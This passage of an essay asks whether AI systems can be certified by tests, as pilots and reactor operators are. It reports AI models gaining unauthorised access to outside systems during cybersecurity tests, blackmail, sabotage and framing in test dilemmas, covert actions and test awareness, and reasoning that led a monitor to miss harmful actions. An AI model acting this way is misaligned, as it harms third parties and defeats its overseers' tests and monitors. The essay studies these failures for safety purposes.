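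Symptom-based procedures address more of the argument because they reduce what a crew needs to recognise. There are far too many possible combinations of faults to rehearse, but the decision to stop the emergency pumps depends on only four conditions. Each is either met or not, which gives 16 combinations, and the operators may stop the pumps in only one of them. An examiner could test all 16. A crew that passed would have shown that it could make this decision correctly after many failures that nobody had foreseen, as long as the instruments were right and the crew followed the procedure under pressure.

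Both assumptions can fail. When a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, the operators lost power to most of their instruments. After they restored a water-level gauge at the first reactor, it showed the fuel still covered when much of it was already exposed. The stall warning on Flight 447 could also mislead a pilot who took silence to mean safety. It stopped whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose.

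After Fukushima, the NRC required American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that workers can connect if the normal supplies of power and cooling fail, whatever the cause. Workers can practice connecting them without predicting the next disaster, but the plan works only if they can reach the equipment and the connections have survived.

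## The argument applied to AI systems certified by testing

No authority has a formal definition of a competent pilot. Regulators list manoeuvres and pass marks, examiners watch candidates perform the manoeuvres, and passengers trust the pilots who pass. Some people conclude that society could similarly trust an AI system that passed a demanding set of tests. Critics can cite Three Mile Island and Flight 447, where licensed crews failed in conditions their examinations had not covered.

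### The driving test as a precedent

Supporters of licensing machines have mostly written about self-driving vehicles. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued in 2015 that such vehicles should have to pass a licensing test, as people do (Degroat, 2015, *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*). They noted that sensors and software differ between manufacturers, so vehicles will perform differently on the road, as drivers do. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) also cited the licensing of pilots and maritime operators, and proposed a programme of simulations, road tests and outside review.

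In The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, Henry Liu and Greg McGuire, who run the Mcity vehicle research centre at Michigan, describe a two-part test they designed. The first part has about 50 tests of ordinary driving, and the second puts the software through rare and very dangerous situations. Several commercial systems have taken the first part, which exposed faults that the developers then had to correct. Liu and McGuire have an interest in the adoption of their test, but Liu acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash, according to Fortune (2024).

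Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) value the licence partly for its effect on the public. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, they suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. They may well be right, but people can have good reason to trust something that does not deserve it, as the passengers on Flight 447 did with their licensed crew.

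The precedent is also weaker than it appears, because human licences have never depended on a test alone. Learner drivers must reach a minimum age, and pilots and reactor operators must complete an approved course. Examiners also know a lot about people in general. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, describes the qualification of military pilots as largely a matter of trust. A commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified trusts that pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions. This trust extends beyond what the tests covered, but the officer has long experience of how trained people behave.

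Nobody has comparable experience of a new AI system, and some assumptions that hold for people fail for machines. A teenager who practises driving in good weather becomes somewhat better at driving in bad weather. Fortune (2015) reported an argument that a driverless car would not improve in this way and would need new software from its manufacturer, although machine learning might change that.

Society accepts imperfect licences for people, and supporters of testing can answer that it should not ask more of machines. But the best reason to board an airliner is the airlines' record on real flights, not their pilots' checks. Self-driving vehicles are beginning to build such a record. Liu and McGuire cite a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis, which found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent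 fewer for injuries. Those figures are strong evidence about the streets where Waymo drives, but much weaker for an icy mountain road.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the US Defense Department, has proposed a form of licensing for autonomous systems that keep learning. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016) notes that such a system may respond differently to the same input over time, which makes comprehensive testing impractical or impossible. Another IDA document explains that, under the proposal, an authority would permit use only within limits identified in testing and would keep collecting evidence during development and operation. A robotaxi company can draw such limits on a map, but a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious equivalent because its users can ask it anything.

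### One model in many copies

A pilot's licence covers one person, but tests of an AI model apply to every copy a company runs. The results are more informative than pooled results from many pilots, because every run describes the system that will go into use, while the pooled results describe only the pilots' average. A company can also run thousands of scenarios overnight and so establish a much tighter upper bound on the failure rate than a pilot's checks could, though only for the tested conditions.

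Outside those conditions, using many copies of one model is dangerous because they can all fail at once. If 100 flight crews meet the same novel emergency and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, about ten will fail, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. If 100 copies of one model meet it instead, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy fail, the average number of failures is still ten, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 copies fail.

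Real cases lie between these extremes. About a dozen operators at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse made the same mistake because they had learned the same rule. Copies of a language model do not always respond alike, because their output is partly random. But a second copy is a poor check on the first if both are prone to the same mistake.

AI systems are also easier to correct. Full-stall practice took years to reach every American airline pilot, but an AI company can retrain a model and replace every copy within weeks. However, training that removes one fault can change behaviour elsewhere, so the company has to test the retrained model again, and the old model's operating record no longer fully applies.

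### Losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal

An AI system can fail in new conditions without losing its skill. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles, by rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles expertly but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, a program that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

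Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for a purpose its trainers did not intend. Tests with the coin in its usual place would have missed the problem, however many were run. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer, but somebody first had to realise that the coin's position mattered.

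Pilot accidents illustrate only the loss of competence. The Three Mile Island operators were trying to save the core, although they resembled the program in the coin experiment in that they were quite effective at keeping the pressurizer from filling when doing so no longer protected the reactor. The crew at Davis-Besse changed their actions once they understood what was happening, whereas the game program ran past the coin even with it in view. One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is therefore to ask whether better information would have corrected the behaviour. If so, training in diagnosis may help, but otherwise it could make the system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

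A related problem appears in language models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models first on documents that discussed a specification, a written account of how a model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could generalise to different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. An examiner who studied only the final stage of training could not have predicted the difference.

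### Tests that a model can recognise

A skilled person who lacks good will can behave perfectly until the examiner leaves, and even well-meaning airline crews tend to give an inspector what the inspector expects. An AI model could behave differently when tested only if it could tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

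Some AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, which became more common when it was absent. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

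More recent incidents show the opposite effect, in which models behaved worse because they treated a real situation as an exercise. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Two of the four models treated what they found as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real.

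Anthropic suggested that training may have encouraged the models to assume they were in a simulation. Many of the training exercises are simulations, so that assumption had usually been right. The operators at Three Mile Island had trusted the pressurizer gauge for a similar reason. But the assumption did not fully explain the models' behavior. When researchers replayed the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

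A third model correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Since better information changed its behaviour, this failure was closer to a mistake. The most serious failure involved a disregard for harm that no pilot in these accidents showed. Anthropic classed both failures as misaligned, meaning contrary to how it intended its models to behave, though it found no sign that any of the four models was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task.

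The researchers could also replay the moment of a harmful action with a different model in place of the original, something the French investigators of Flight 447 could only imagine doing with another crew. In the most serious incident, the original model avoided the harmful action in about 23 per cent of replays. Most of the others avoided it more than half the time, and two always did. But one of those two, Claude Opus 5, almost never did so when another, fairly similar incident was replayed, so its perfect result in the first was a very poor guide to its behaviour in the second. The replays covered only a single step and began from another model's actions, so they are a rough guide to what each model would have done on its own.

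Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed behaviour this serious. None included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company has since added one, much as regulators added high-altitude stalls to the pilots' syllabus. The model from the worst incident took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of its 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent of theirs. The newer models did this only after writing that the setting was simulated, which was true, so the test cannot show what they would do if they believed it was real.

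A recognisable test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. Pilots also know when they are in a simulator, but examiners can ask them afterwards what they were thinking and expect a fairly honest answer. The model in the most serious incident admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its reply.

Some situations cannot safely be part of a test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI system a real chance of acting against its developers and succeeding. His *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) distinguishes good behaviour on safe inputs from good behaviour on dangerous ones. A developer who wants to avoid the danger can test only the safe inputs, or imitations of the dangerous ones that the system might recognise. Air France, by contrast, could have used its simulators to train crews for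 loss of airspeed over the ocean without putting anyone at risk.

### How far good behaviour carries over

AI researchers can make the comparison that is missing for pilots, because they can keep testing models that fail. They can also train one model in several ways and compare the results. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* with Claude Sonnet 4, by then an older model. They tested versions of it in three fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

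The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour. The amounts are in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes.

| Added training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
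| Advising people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice training, the model only replied to a person who faced the dilemma, but the improvement carried over to a test in which the model itself had to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

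The last two versions in the table scored almost the same on the dilemmas, but the one trained on advice did better in a broader audit of misbehaviour. This directly supports the premise that two candidates can behave alike in the tested conditions and differently elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on scenarios like those in the test, it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that training on scenarios like the test's can hide a problem without removing much of it.

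The same experiments count against the strong form of the argument, which holds that passing a test is no evidence of conduct in situations the test did not cover. Among models trained on different sets of documents about the constitution, those that answered questions about it more accurately also resorted to blackmail less often, although the constitution does not directly mention the dilemma they faced. However, models trained on more text tended to do better on both measures, so the test scores may mainly have reflected the amount of training.

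In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Improvement on one test therefore predicted improvement on others, but all the tests covered failures that researchers had already identified.

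In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the other results, because Kutasov and colleagues were looking for methods that generalized and found several that did not. They also acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried.

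The weak form of the argument therefore applies to AI systems at least as well as to pilots, and the strong form is wrong for both. For AI, there is also good evidence for an intermediate claim, that the value of passing a test depends on how the system learned to pass it.

### Evidence besides behaviour

People who doubt that tests are enough generally want to keep them. The first step in Carlsmith's plan, and the only one that is behavioural certification, is to check that an AI system follows instructions on safe inputs. Developers would then establish that it is not only pretending to follow them, study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can predict it, and give it instructions that rule out harmful action.

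Some of the additional evidence can come from the training itself. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the company's most serious incident. Only one version practised on tasks that it could not legitimately complete, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which staff found more usable. That version had scored slightly worse in the company's alignment tests, but within the range seen between training runs. Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises was less prone to the biased reasoning seen in the incident. A record of what the released model had practised would have been a better warning than its test scores.

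Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures during training make a trait more common. Such measurements could show that training rewards an unwanted trait before any test detects that trait. Similarly, anyone who knew the limits of the Lynchburg simulator could have predicted the mistake at Three Mile Island without examining any operators.

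Developers can also look for evidence inside the system, and they often read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Lindsey expects this to reveal less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Written reasoning can also mislead. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions in the most serious incident, because the reasoning had led it to treat the setting as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes as it works.

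These methods are still far from a full inspection. Anthropic's analysis of activations gave only weak evidence that the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to more practical problems. Examiners probably won't be able to read an AI system's goals directly any time soon.

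The most demanding proposal is to require a mathematical proof of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call for a formal statement of what counts as safe, a mathematical model of the world, and a way to verify that the system stays safe in that model. Nobody has ever asked this of a pilot, which is why supporters of testing point to licences. Such a proof could cover countless situations that no examiner had thought of, but only if the model of the world was accurate. Steam never formed in the loops of the Lynchburg simulator, for example, so a proof based on that simulator might well have classed cutting back the water whenever the pressurizer filled as safe.
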